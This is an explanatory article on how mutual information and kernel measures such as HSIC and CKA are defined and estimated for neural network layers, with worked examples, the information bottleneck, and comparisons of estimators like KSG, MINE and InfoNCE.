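# Measuring how neural network representations depend on inputs and outputs: mutual information, kernel measures and what they show about learned features

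## Mutual information between a layer and its inputs or outputs

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's numbers, one for each of its units, or neurons. These numbers are the layer's activations, and the full list for one input is the layer's representation of that input. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good enough, without anyone specifying what the representations should be.

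For a given set of inputs, we can ask what a layer of a trained network retains about the input, the correct label, or the activations of another layer. A layer in an image classifier might still distinguish every photograph from every other, or it might map all the photographs of dogs to nearly the same point. We can rarely tell which by looking at the raw activations.

Researchers have often used measures of statistical dependence to study how a layer relates to a network's inputs and outputs. The best known is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and is measured in bits. Kernel measures, which are computed from the similarities between pairs of inputs, are a common alternative. Both kinds of score depend on the network and on how the researcher set up the measurement, and much of the difficulty lies in separating these two influences.

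### Entropy and mutual information

X is an input drawn at random, Y is its label, and T is the representation that a given layer produces for X. The weights of a trained network are fixed, so T is random only because X is. A layer of 500 units counts as one variable, whose values are lists of 500 numbers. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe this convention as their first important insight.

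Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before seeing its value:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the values t that T can take, and p(t) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, after one learns X. Mutual information is the difference:

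I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(X) − H(X|T)

It comes out the same in both directions. An equivalent formula compares the probability of each pair of values with what it would be if the variables had nothing to do with each other:

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

If X and T are independent, every ratio equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. Conversely, if the mutual information is 0, X and T are independent.

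A small example makes this concrete. There are four equally likely inputs, two in class A and two in class B, and a layer with a single unit. (The last three columns come into use further on.)

| Input | Label Y | Unit T | Next unit S | Relabelled unit T′ | Other label Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | outer |
| x₂ | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | inner |
| x₃ | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | inner |
| x₄ | B | −1 | 0 | −1 | outer |

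T is 0 half of the time, and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, so H(T) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The input determines T exactly, so H(T|X) = 0 and **I(X;T) = 1.5 bits**. Identifying the input takes 2 bits, and T provides half a bit less because it has the same value for x₂ and x₃.

The label's initial uncertainty is 1 bit. An activation of 1 means the class is A, and an activation of −1 means it is B. An activation of 0, which happens half of the time, leaves the full bit of uncertainty. So H(Y|T) = 0.5 bit and **I(T;Y) = 0.5 bit**. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that I(X;T) cannot exceed H(T), which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of values. A unit with three values can therefore carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about its input, however those values are assigned.

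Suppose the label is instead Z, which separates the two outer inputs from the two inner ones. T is 0 for the inner inputs and nonzero for the outer ones, so it determines Z and I(T;Z) is 1 bit. The correlation between T and Z is still zero, because the activations of the two outer inputs cancel. Mutual information can detect dependence that does not appear in the covariance, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, give as a main advantage over the linear correlation coefficient.

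### The data processing inequality

Each layer in a plain feedforward network computes its activations from the previous layer alone. The label Y, the input X, the layer activations T₁, T₂, … and the network's answer Ŷ therefore form a Markov chain, Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. The label comes first because it occurs together with the input in the data, but the network receives only the input.

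By the data processing inequality, processing a variable in such a chain without further access to the source cannot add information about the source. Across K layers, mutual information with the input therefore never increases from one layer to the next, and neither does mutual information with the target output.

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_K;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_K) ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

In the table, S is the output of a next layer that applies the rectified linear unit, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. S gives x₄ the same value as x₂ and x₃, so from T to S, information about the input falls from 1.5 bits to 0.81 and information about the label falls from 0.5 bit to 0.31. No later layer that receives only S can recover the lost information.

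The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the label as any layer of the network does. A good classifier keeps the information it needs and puts it into a form that its last layer can use. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, point out that the first sequence holds with equality only if every layer is a sufficient statistic of its input, meaning that it keeps all of the input's information about the label.

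Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer. In these networks, the chain holds only if T includes everything passed forward at that depth. The inequality holds for the true mutual information, but estimates computed from rounded activations need not obey it, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) shows.

### Three measurements

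I(X;T) measures how finely the layer still distinguishes its inputs. It does not depend on a task, so any camera noise the layer preserves counts in full. It also requires the most care of these measurements, because in a deterministic network it reduces to H(T), which is typically either infinite or the logarithm of the dataset's size.

I(T;Y) measures how much an ideal decoder of any complexity could reduce uncertainty about the label Y by using the layer T. It cannot exceed H(Y), which is 1 bit for two balanced classes. When Y is the true label, I(T;Y) measures information relevant to the task. Replacing Y with the network's own output Ŷ makes the measurement nearly uninformative for a deterministic feedforward network, because every layer determines the output and I(T;Ŷ) therefore equals H(Ŷ) at every depth. Tishby and Zaslavsky use I(Y;Ŷ) to evaluate the network as a whole. Dividing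 it by I(X;Y) gives the fraction of the input's information about the label that reaches the output.

The remaining measurement is the dependence between two representations, either two layers of one network or layers of two networks that receive the same inputs. Each representation's mutual information with the input X does not show whether the two preserve the same distinctions. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and one network has a unit that separates x₁ and x₂ from x₃ and x₄, while another has a unit that separates x₁ and x₃ from x₂ and x₄. Each unit carries 1 bit about the input, but the mutual information between the two units is zero.

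### From infomax to the information bottleneck

The idea of judging a layer by its mutual information predates modern deep learning. Linsker proposed in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1988) that the connections into each layer should develop so that its outputs convey as much information as possible about its inputs, given processing noise and limits on the wiring. He called this principle, which requires no labels, maximum information preservation, or infomax.

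Noise is essential to the proposal. In *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, Linsker solved the problem for linear cells with Gaussian noise and observed that the information grows without limit if the weights can. When he made the noise increase with connection length, the best solutions included cells with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, a pattern also found in the retina.

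Infomax rewards a layer for keeping everything it can. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the complaint that this leaves out relevance. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and still loses nothing about the words. If the goal is to recognise the speaker, though, the transcript has thrown away the wrong part. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable, so they built that variable into the objective. Choose the (possibly random) mapping from X to T that minimises

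I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the cost of keeping detail about the input, the second is the reward for keeping information about Y, and β sets the exchange rate. At β = 0 the best code sends every input to a single point. As β grows, the code becomes more and more detailed. The optimal mapping satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp( −β D[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ] )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In words, an input goes to a codeword whose label probabilities resemble its own. Whether two inputs look alike plays no part.

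The unit T in the table scores poorly by this standard. A code that merged x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ would keep 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, for a score of 1 − β. T scores 1.5 − 0.5β, which is higher, and so worse, at every positive β, because the only two inputs it merges have different labels.

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the objective to deep networks. They proposed plotting each layer by its information about the input and its information about the label, and comparing the layers with the best trade-off that the data allow. They also gave a reason to want compression. An estimate of I(T;Y) from n samples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes and K is the effective number of values that T takes, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Ten extra bits about the input therefore make this bound about a thousand times larger.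 They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. That seems stronger than the argument supports, because the bound describes a worst case, and a layer with a bound too large to be useful may still generalise well. The path they drew through the layers was also a hypothesis, which they did not test with measurements. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured small networks two years later and reported compression during training, which other researchers have disputed.

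### What invariance buys and what it costs

Mutual information was appealing for this purpose partly because it does not change under any invertible relabelling of T. The column T′ swaps the unit's values 0 and 1. The formula depends only on how often values occur together, so I(X;T′) is still 1.5 bits and I(T′;Y) is still 0.5 bits. Kraskov and colleagues give a short proof for continuous variables. A smooth invertible map rescales the joint density and the separate densities by the same factors, which cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm.

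Mutual information does not change when a layer's values are transformed invertibly, so it can be used to compare networks without matching their units. Two networks that start training from different random weights generally do not develop matching units. One might hold two quantities a and b in separate units while another holds a + b and a − b. A unit-by-unit comparison would find a mismatch, but mutual information is the same for both pairs because each can be recovered from the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that interpreting a single neuron is "practically meaningless", which goes well beyond what this invariance implies.

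The drawback is that mutual information does not reflect how the information is arranged. T and T′ both carry the full bit about the label Z, but a single threshold on T classifies at most three of the four inputs correctly, because the outer inputs lie on either side of the inner ones, while a threshold of 0.5 on T′ classifies all four correctly. Units in a network compute something close to thresholds on weighted sums, so this difference may matter more to the next layer than the number of bits.

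Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that, with a finite set of inputs and a deterministic labelling rule, shuffling the inputs at random leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it cannot separate a simple rule from an essentially random one. They therefore make the labels slightly noisy, with probabilities that depend on the distance from the decision boundary. Linsker's noise had a similar effect. In his simplest model, noise shifts each input a short distance before the network assigns it to an output. The information then equals the entropy of the outputs minus a penalty proportional to the total length of the borders between regions, which favours compact regions. In both cases, the mutual information depends on distance because of the noise, which the researcher has to choose.

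The usefulness of a representation can depend heavily on how its information is arranged. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) used encoders designed to be invertible, which keeps the true mutual information at its maximum whatever the weights. Training still raised both the *estimated* mutual information and classification accuracy. The paper then trained an invertible encoder adversarially, and a linear classifier did significantly worse on the resulting representation than on raw pixels, although no information had been lost. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) reported that maximising information about the whole input was often insufficient for learning useful representations. It proposed maximising the average information between the representation and local regions of the input, which also imposes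 structure that mutual information alone does not.

### Kernels, Gram matrices and centring

Kernel methods start from how the activations are arranged. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two data points. The linear kernel is the dot product of their activation vectors, which is the sum of the unit-by-unit products. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the points and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, the inputs x₁ and x₂ in the table, whose activations differ by 1, have a similarity of 0.61, while x₁ and x₄, whose activations differ by 2, have a similarity of 0.14.

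The Gram matrix is the table of these scores for all pairs of n inputs. It is n × n regardless of the number of units in the layer, so layers of 512 and 4,096 units have Gram matrices of the same size, and again their units don't need to be matched. For T and the linear kernel, the entry for x₁ with itself is 1, the entry for x₁ with x₄ is −1, and every entry involving x₂ or x₃ is 0.

Centring removes whatever all the inputs have in common. Adding 5 to each of the unit's activations would make them 6, 5, 5 and 4. All the dot products would then lie between 16 and 36, and every input would seem similar to every other. Centring subtracts from each entry in the table the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. For x₁ and x₄ this gives 24 − 30 − 20 + 25 = −1, the same entry as before the shift.

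Measures such as HSIC and CKA score how well two centred tables agree, either for two layers or for a layer and the labels. These scores are not in bits, and they can change under transformations that leave mutual information unchanged. Rotating a layer's axes does not change the linear table, but stretching one axis or replacing T by T′ does. The dependence these measures detect also varies with the kernel. With the linear kernel, the score for T and the label Z is zero because the two are uncorrelated, while a Gaussian kernel detects their dependence.

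## Defining and estimating mutual information in a deterministic network

In the four-input example, I(X;T) was 1.5 bits because the unit had exactly the same value for two of the inputs. Real networks rarely produce exact ties. A classifier may give two photographs of dogs nearly identical activations, but the values usually differ in later decimal places, and any difference, however small, makes the two inputs fully distinguishable when mutual information is calculated. For most deterministic networks, the exact I(X;T) is therefore either infinite or a constant that does not depend on what the network learned. To get an informative number, researchers have to change the definition and then estimate the new quantity from a limited number of inputs.

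### Infinite or constant

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and a unit copies it, so that T = X. The first k binary digits of T can take 2ᵏ equally likely values, so they provide k bits of information about X. Each further digit adds another bit, and T has infinitely many digits, so the mutual information between X and T is infinite. It is still infinite if the activation is divided by 1,000, because X can be recovered exactly from the result.

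Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if two conditions hold. First, at least part of the input distribution must have a continuous density. Second, the activation function must be either smooth with a strictly positive slope, like tanh and the sigmoid, or bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches and shrinks distances by no more than a fixed factor. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, is bi-Lipschitz. The result holds even for narrow layers, because a single real number can have infinitely many digits.

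The exceptions are activation functions that map whole regions of the input to a single value. A step unit outputs only 0 or 1, so k of them carry at most k bits. With ReLU, some weight settings give a layer only a few distinct values, so I(X;T) is finite. But a ReLU unit that is zero for half of the inputs and varies continuously over the other half carries infinitely many bits, so using ReLU does not guarantee a finite I(X;T).

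Researchers often avoid the infinity by treating the dataset as the whole population, with each of its n inputs having probability 1/n. The entropy of X is then log₂ n, and I(X;T) equals log₂ n at every layer that keeps the inputs distinct. For 50,000 images, this is 15.6 bits at every such layer, both before and after training. Amjad and Geiger point out that the value can change only when the activations for two inputs go from different to exactly the same, or the reverse. The label term has the same problem, because activations that identify an image also identify its label in the dataset. I(T;Y) therefore equals H(Y) at these layers, even in a network with random weights.

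Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had plotted I(X;T) rising and falling during the training of a deterministic tanh network, where the true value cannot change. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that these changes had to come from rounding the activations. The changes may still reflect something real about the network, but they don't measure mutual information between the input and the layer's actual activations.

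### Noise, bins and random projections

Adding random noise to the activations hides their late digits. If the noise has a continuous distribution, Amjad and Geiger note, this is enough to make I(X;T) finite. The calculation is short for a single unit whose activation is Gaussian with standard deviation s, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation β. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πev). (For continuous variables this is a differential entropy, which can be negative, but differences between two of them behave as before.) The noisy activation has variance s² + β², and once we know the input, only the noise's variance β² remains. Subtracting the two entropies gives

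I = ½ log₂(1 + s²/β²)

With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the unit carries 3.33 bits. Multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the score to 6.64 bits. Halving β also raises the score, by almost one bit per unit. A noise-based score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the size of β relative to the activations.

Goldfeld and colleagues dealt with this by making the noise part of the network. Each hidden layer in their model computes its usual function and then adds independent Gaussian noise to every unit, during both training and measurement, and the next layer receives the noisy values. Larger activations then do protect the signal, and the data processing inequality holds, but the measured network is no longer the ordinary deterministic one. To test the effect of this change, they trained small convolutional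 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The deterministic version made about 50 validation errors, as did the versions with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. There were 86 errors at β = 0.2 and about 2,200 at β = 0.5. Small amounts of noise thus seem harmless to the classifier, but the mutual information estimate still depends on which of the acceptable values of β the researcher picks.

Binning replaces each activation with the interval that contains it. In a deterministic network the input determines the bin, so I(X;Bin(T)) equals the entropy of the binned activations. For the four-input unit T, this is 0.81 bits with two bins, one for positive activations and one for the rest, and 1.5 bits with three bins that separate its values. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed I(X;Bin(T)) at several bin widths for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, which has 4,096 equally likely inputs. As the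 bins shrank, the curves flattened towards the constant log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

The bin width plays roughly the same role as β, and the estimate is just as sensitive to the scale of the activations. Letting the bins span each unit's observed range removes that sensitivity, but a single extreme activation can then widen all of that unit's bins. Amjad and Geiger suggest choosing bins for the property of interest instead of trying to approximate the true mutual information, which is impossible when it is infinite. For instance, they use a single threshold in the label term to favour representations that allow a simple decision.

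A third approach, slicing, projects X onto a random direction in the input space and T onto a random direction in the activation space, computes the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many draws. Ziv Goldfeld and Kristjan Greenewald proposed this average, called sliced mutual information, in 2021. It is often finite where I(X;T) is not, because one projection of the input usually does not determine one projection of the layer. For example, if the input is two independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance and the layer copies both, the ordinary mutual information is infinite. Two projections at an angle α have correlation cos α and mutual information −log₂|sin α| bits, which averages to exactly 1 bit over all angles. Multiplying the activations by 10 does not change this average.

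Sliced mutual information can violate the data processing inequality. Suppose one unit in a layer of 500 equals the label (coded as +1 or −1) and the others contain only noise. A random projection of this layer is almost all noise, so its sliced information about the label is close to zero. If the next layer keeps only the useful unit, the sliced information rises to 1 bit, even though the network has gained no information about the label. This could be an advantage when measuring how easily a later layer can find the label. Slicing also doesn't solve the problem of treating a finite dataset as the population. Almost any projection keeps n distinct points distinct, so the sliced information about the input is still log₂ n bits.

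### Estimating from counts and distances

The simplest way to estimate mutual information from n samples is to count how many inputs fall into each bin, divide by n to get probabilities, and put them into the entropy formula. This works for one unit or a few, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. *Information Flows of Diverse Autoencoders* (Lee and Jo, 2021) gives the example of 20 units with two bins each, which have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. When most inputs land in their own bin, the estimate is close to log₂ n regardless of what the network computes. Using two bins per unit and 10,000 images, Goldfeld and colleagues got roughly log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits for every layer of an MNIST network at every stage of training.

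If the definition includes Gaussian noise, mutual information can be estimated without bins. Goldfeld and colleagues run all n inputs through the network, record each activation vector just before the layer adds its noise, and place a Gaussian of width β on each one. The resulting Gaussian mixture approximates the distribution of the noisy layer, and they compute its entropy by drawing random points from it. Then they run each input through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, to estimate the entropy that remains when the input is known. The mutual information is the first entropy minus the second.

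They proved that this estimator's error shrinks as 1/√n, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of units, and that no estimator of such entropies can avoid this exponential growth. For one of their small networks, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would have required 4 billion samples. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) They used 4 million instead, after checking that adding more did not change the result.

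Artemy Kolchinsky and Brendan Tracey found a cheaper route in 2017, with bounds on a mixture's entropy that need only the distances between its centres. When noise enters only at the layer in question, the bounds on the mutual information take the form

−(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/cβ²) ]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the noiseless activations of inputs i and j. Setting c = 2 gives an upper bound and c = 8 a lower bound. The inner sum measures how crowded the neighbourhood of input i is, and with c = 2 its terms are the Gaussian kernel scores from the previous section with bandwidth β. For the four-input unit T and β = 0.1, both bounds come to 1.5 bits, since the noise is too small to confuse 0 with 1. With β = 1 they spread out to 0.17 and 0.54 bits. The bounds are most useful when points are either nearly identical or far apart compared with the noise.

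Mixture estimates also have a ceiling. When the noise enters only at the measured layer, an estimate from n centres cannexceed log₂ n bits, because at best the noise leaves all n sampled inputs distinguishable. For example, ten independent units like the one above, with s = 1 and β = 0.1, carry 33.3 bits about inputs from a continuous population, but a mixture of 50,000 points would give an estimate of at most 15.6 bits.

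Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimator, known as KSG, uses distances in another way. For each sampled pair (xᵢ, tᵢ), it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in T. It then counts the points that lie within that distance in X alone, nₓ, and in T alone, nₜ. If X and T are strongly dependent, points that are close in X are also close in T, so these counts stay small. The estimate in nats is

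ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of [ ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nₜ + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The neighbourhoods shrink where data are dense and grow where they are sparse, so nobody has to choose a bin width.

Suppose we apply this estimator to a deterministic layer, again with T = X. Both counts are then k − 1 for every point, and the estimate is ψ(n) − ψ(k), whatever the distribution of the input. With k = 3 and 10,000 samples this is 12.0 bits, and each doubling of the sample adds one more. The true value is infinite, but nothing in the output shows this. The estimate also depends on scale. If X and T are single numbers, multiplying T by 10 lowers the estimate by about 3.3 bits, whereas the same change raised the noise-based score by 3.3. Rescaling both variables to unit variance beforehand prevents this. Another problem is that in high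 dimensions even the nearest neighbours are not very close. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, say that such traditional methods often fail once X and T together have more than about ten dimensions.

### Trained critics and their ceilings

For large layers, researchers have mostly used estimators that train a second network, called a critic. The critic gives each pair (x, t) a score g(x, t) and learns to separate true pairs, in which t is the representation of x, from mismatched pairs, in which t comes from another input. How well the scores can separate the two kinds of pair depends on the mutual information.

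MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains the critic to maximise the right-hand side of

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[g] − ln E_mismatched[e^g]

where E is an average over the pairs named in the subscript. The two sides are equal when g is the logarithm of p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)), the ratio in the definition of mutual information, plus any constant. The trouble is in the second term. A few mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate the average of e^g, so the estimate jumps about from batch to batch. The logarithm of a sample average is also biased, and an estimate from a finite batch is no longer a strict lower bound. An estimator called NWJ replaces the second term with the average of e^(g−1). Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, describe it as less variable but looser. Another, SMILE, clips the scores in the exponential to a fixed range, which steadies it at the cost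 of some bias.

InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. For a batch of K pairs, the critic scores each input against all K representations, and the estimate is

(1/K) Σᵢ ln [ e^g(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^g(xᵢ,tⱼ) ) ]

The score of the correct match appears in the numerator and again as one of the K terms in the denominator's sum, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. Even a perfect critic, which always picks the correct match in a batch of 128, gives an estimate of only 7 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues observed this plateau on synthetic data whose true mutual information was 8 bits. For a deterministic layer, whose I(X;T) is infinite, a good enough critic would also give 7 bits with a batch of 128 and 8 bits with a batch of 256.

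David McAllester and Karl Stratos showed that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information that N samples can support, without assumptions about the distribution, is at most of order log N. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem. Roughly, the limit arises because N different sampled inputs might still have come from a population of only about N² equally likely inputs, since a sample of N from that population would often contain no repeats. The mutual information in such a population is at most 2 log₂ N bits, so no method can guarantee a higher value from the sample alone, even if the true value is a thousand bits.

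The theorem limits only the values an estimator can guarantee, so an estimator without guarantees can give larger ones. MINDE, for example, trains a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from data. The network denoises one variable with and without access to the other, and MINDE adds up the squared differences between the two predictions over all noise levels. In a test with 64-dimensional variables and a true value of 128 nats, Foresti and colleagues got about 100 nats from MINDE for Gaussian data. They got only 50 after transforming each component to a uniform distribution, which doesn't change the mutual information. MINDE's estimates therefore go well beyond log N, but their error depends heavily on features of the data that don't affect the mutual information.

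Critics can also overfit. Abdelaleem and colleagues trained them on 256 pairs of 500-dimensional variables with 4 bits of shared information. The estimate on the training pairs rose past the true value without any visible change in the curve, while the estimate on held-out pairs rose at first and then collapsed. They therefore report the *training* estimate from the point when the held-out estimate peaks. This worked well in their tests and never overshot the true value by much, but a value computed on the critic's own training data is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

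### Labels and the probe bound

Most of these difficulties shrink when the second variable is a class label. I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), which is 3.32 bits for ten balanced classes, far below any ceiling that the sample size imposes. There is also a simple lower bound. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen activations t and outputs a probability q(y|t) for each label, and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(y|t) for the correct label, on new inputs. This loss splits into two parts:

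cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + average of D[ p(y|t) ‖ q(y|t) ]

The first is the uncertainty about the label that no decoder could remove. The second is the divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y|T), and since I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T),

**I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy**

With ten balanced classes and a loss of 0.5 bits, the mutual information between the layer and the label is at least 3.32 − 0.5 = 2.82 bits. Most software reports the loss in nats, and a loss of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, which lowers the bound to 2.60 bits. The idea of using an approximate conditional distribution in the formula comes from David Barber and Felix Agakov, and Gritsai and colleagues list several later estimators that use it.

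The bound holds for any probe, even a bad one, so a low value may be due to the probe rather than the layer. In the four-input example, T and T′ both carry the full bit about the label Z. A logistic probe on T has only one threshold, so it can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit and its bound is zero. On T′, the same kind of probe can reach a loss near zero and a bound near 1 bit. An overconfident probe can even have a loss above H(Y), which makes the bound negative and useless. Some researchers deliberately keep this dependence on the probe and measure *usable* information, the amount that a chosen class of decoders can extract.

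The loss must come from inputs that the probe did not train on. A flexible enough probe can memorise its training set and reach a loss of zero, which would appear to show that any layer with a distinct activation for each training input contains all the information about the label. This is another form of the constant from the start of the section. A finite test set also introduces sampling error, so the bound needs an error bar.

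### Benchmarks with known answers

To test estimators, researchers need data whose mutual information they know. They can start with a simple distribution whose mutual information is known and apply an invertible transformation to each variable, which makes estimation harder without changing the mutual information. They can also pair images that have only their class in common. If the class is recognisable from each image, the mutual information equals the entropy of the class.

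Foresti and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2026 and found that no estimator was best in every case. With one to three dimensions per variable, nearest-neighbour estimators were generally more accurate than critics, especially at high mutual information, and needed much less computation. Critics worked well when samples were few and the true mutual information was low, but failed when it was high, as the theory predicts. Making the critic larger hardly helped. Diffusion estimators scaled best to many dimensions and high mutual information but needed the most data.

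Their image tests are the closest to real representations. They paired images by class in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, which is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. For CIFAR-10 they used a trained network's features instead of pixels. The table gives the errors in nats when the true value is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. WKL is a weighted nearest-neighbour method, and MINDE-C is a version of MINDE.

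| Estimator | MNIST pixels (784 numbers) | CIFAR-10 features (16 numbers) | CIFAR-10 features (512 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |

On 16 features, KSG was essentially exact, while the related WKL estimator was off by the full 2.30 nats. Foresti and colleagues report that the critics were nearly perfect on features of either size but failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. They conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which should in principle learn the compression themselves. However, the test favours compression, because the two images in a pair share only their class, which is what a good classifier's features retain. There is no reason to expect the same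 success with I(X;T), which depends on every detail of the input.

Estimators can fail even on a simple dependence if it is strong enough. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. A correlation of 0.999999 gives 6.56 nats. Near that correlation, an error of one in a million in ρ, roughly the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers, changes the result substantially. Foresti and colleagues saw estimates level off near 6.56 nats in low dimensions and suspect that this numerical instability is part of the reason.

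Abdelaleem and colleagues tested when critics can estimate mutual information accurately in hundreds of dimensions. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information through a set of hidden variables, mixed by random networks. With 10 hidden variables, a few hundred samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100, the critics recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 they gave no reliable estimate. Accuracy depended on the dimension of the shared structure rather than the number of units. This is encouraging for wide layers with simple structure, though nobody knows in advance whether a given layer has it.

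They also tested their procedure on 40 standard problems with up to 50 dimensions. For a pair of 50-dimensional Gaussian variables with 1.62 nats of mutual information, plain InfoNCE had given 1.40, and their procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03. For a harder spiral-shaped problem with 1.02 nats, InfoNCE had given 0.70, and their procedure gave 0.97 ± 0.24. For pairs of noisy MNIST digits that shared only their class, where the true value was 3.3 bits, they obtained 3.13 ± 0.12 from 16,384 samples.

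In their experiment with noisy CIFAR images, a critic that started from raw pixels gave estimates that were still rising at around 100,000 samples. When they put a frozen, pretrained image network in front of the critic, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits. The pretrained features cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do, but a critic needs far fewer samples to find it there. If one used critics and a fixed dataset to measure successive layers, the estimates might well rise with depth, contrary to the data processing inequality, because critics need fewer samples to find the information in later layers.

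Gritsai and colleagues trained a network, MIST, to take in a whole dataset and estimate its mutual information without formulas for density or bounds. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, generated from 16 families of distributions, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. They report that in these conditions, which are hard for other methods, MIST needed about half as many samples as the next best estimator. A second version outputs quantiles, which give a range of plausible values. Both versions run in a single pass, with no critic to train.

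MIST's limitation comes from its training data. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average mutual information of the training problems that could have produced the sample, which is sensible if the new data resemble those problems. Gritsai and colleagues got good results on unseen families of distributions, but these were also synthetic, and a layer with thousands of units lies far outside the range of dimensions covered. They provide a check that flags data very unlike the training set. For a deterministic layer, MIST would return a finite number for an infinite quantity, as would every other estimator here.

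### Choosing an estimator

The choice of estimator depends first on the question. For information about a label, a probe evaluated on held-out data is usually the best first choice, since it gives a valid lower bound at almost any layer size. Trying a stronger probe shows how much of the shortfall comes from the probe. For one unit or a handful, the KSG estimator is accurate and takes little compute, provided the true value is finite.

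Measuring information about the input requires choosing the noise, bins or projections before choosing an estimator. For a small layer with noise, the mixture estimator or the pairwise bounds are the natural choice. The result should include β and the typical size of the activations. Lee and Jo found that large activations tend to inflate entropy estimates and small ones to deflate them, whatever the method, so differences between layers can reflect differences in scale. They used sigmoid units almost throughout their networks to keep the scales similar, and estimated information with matrix-based entropy, a kernel method that avoids counting cells.

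For two high-dimensional representations, critics are often the only practical option. Abdelaleem and colleagues suggest starting with InfoNCE, because it is stable, and comparing its estimate with the logarithm of the batch size. If the estimate is close to that logarithm, the true value is probably higher, and a larger batch or a different estimator such as SMILE is needed. They then widen the critic's internal representation until the estimate stops rising. A large disagreement between InfoNCE and SMILE also suggests that the mutual information is too high for at least one of them to estimate accurately.

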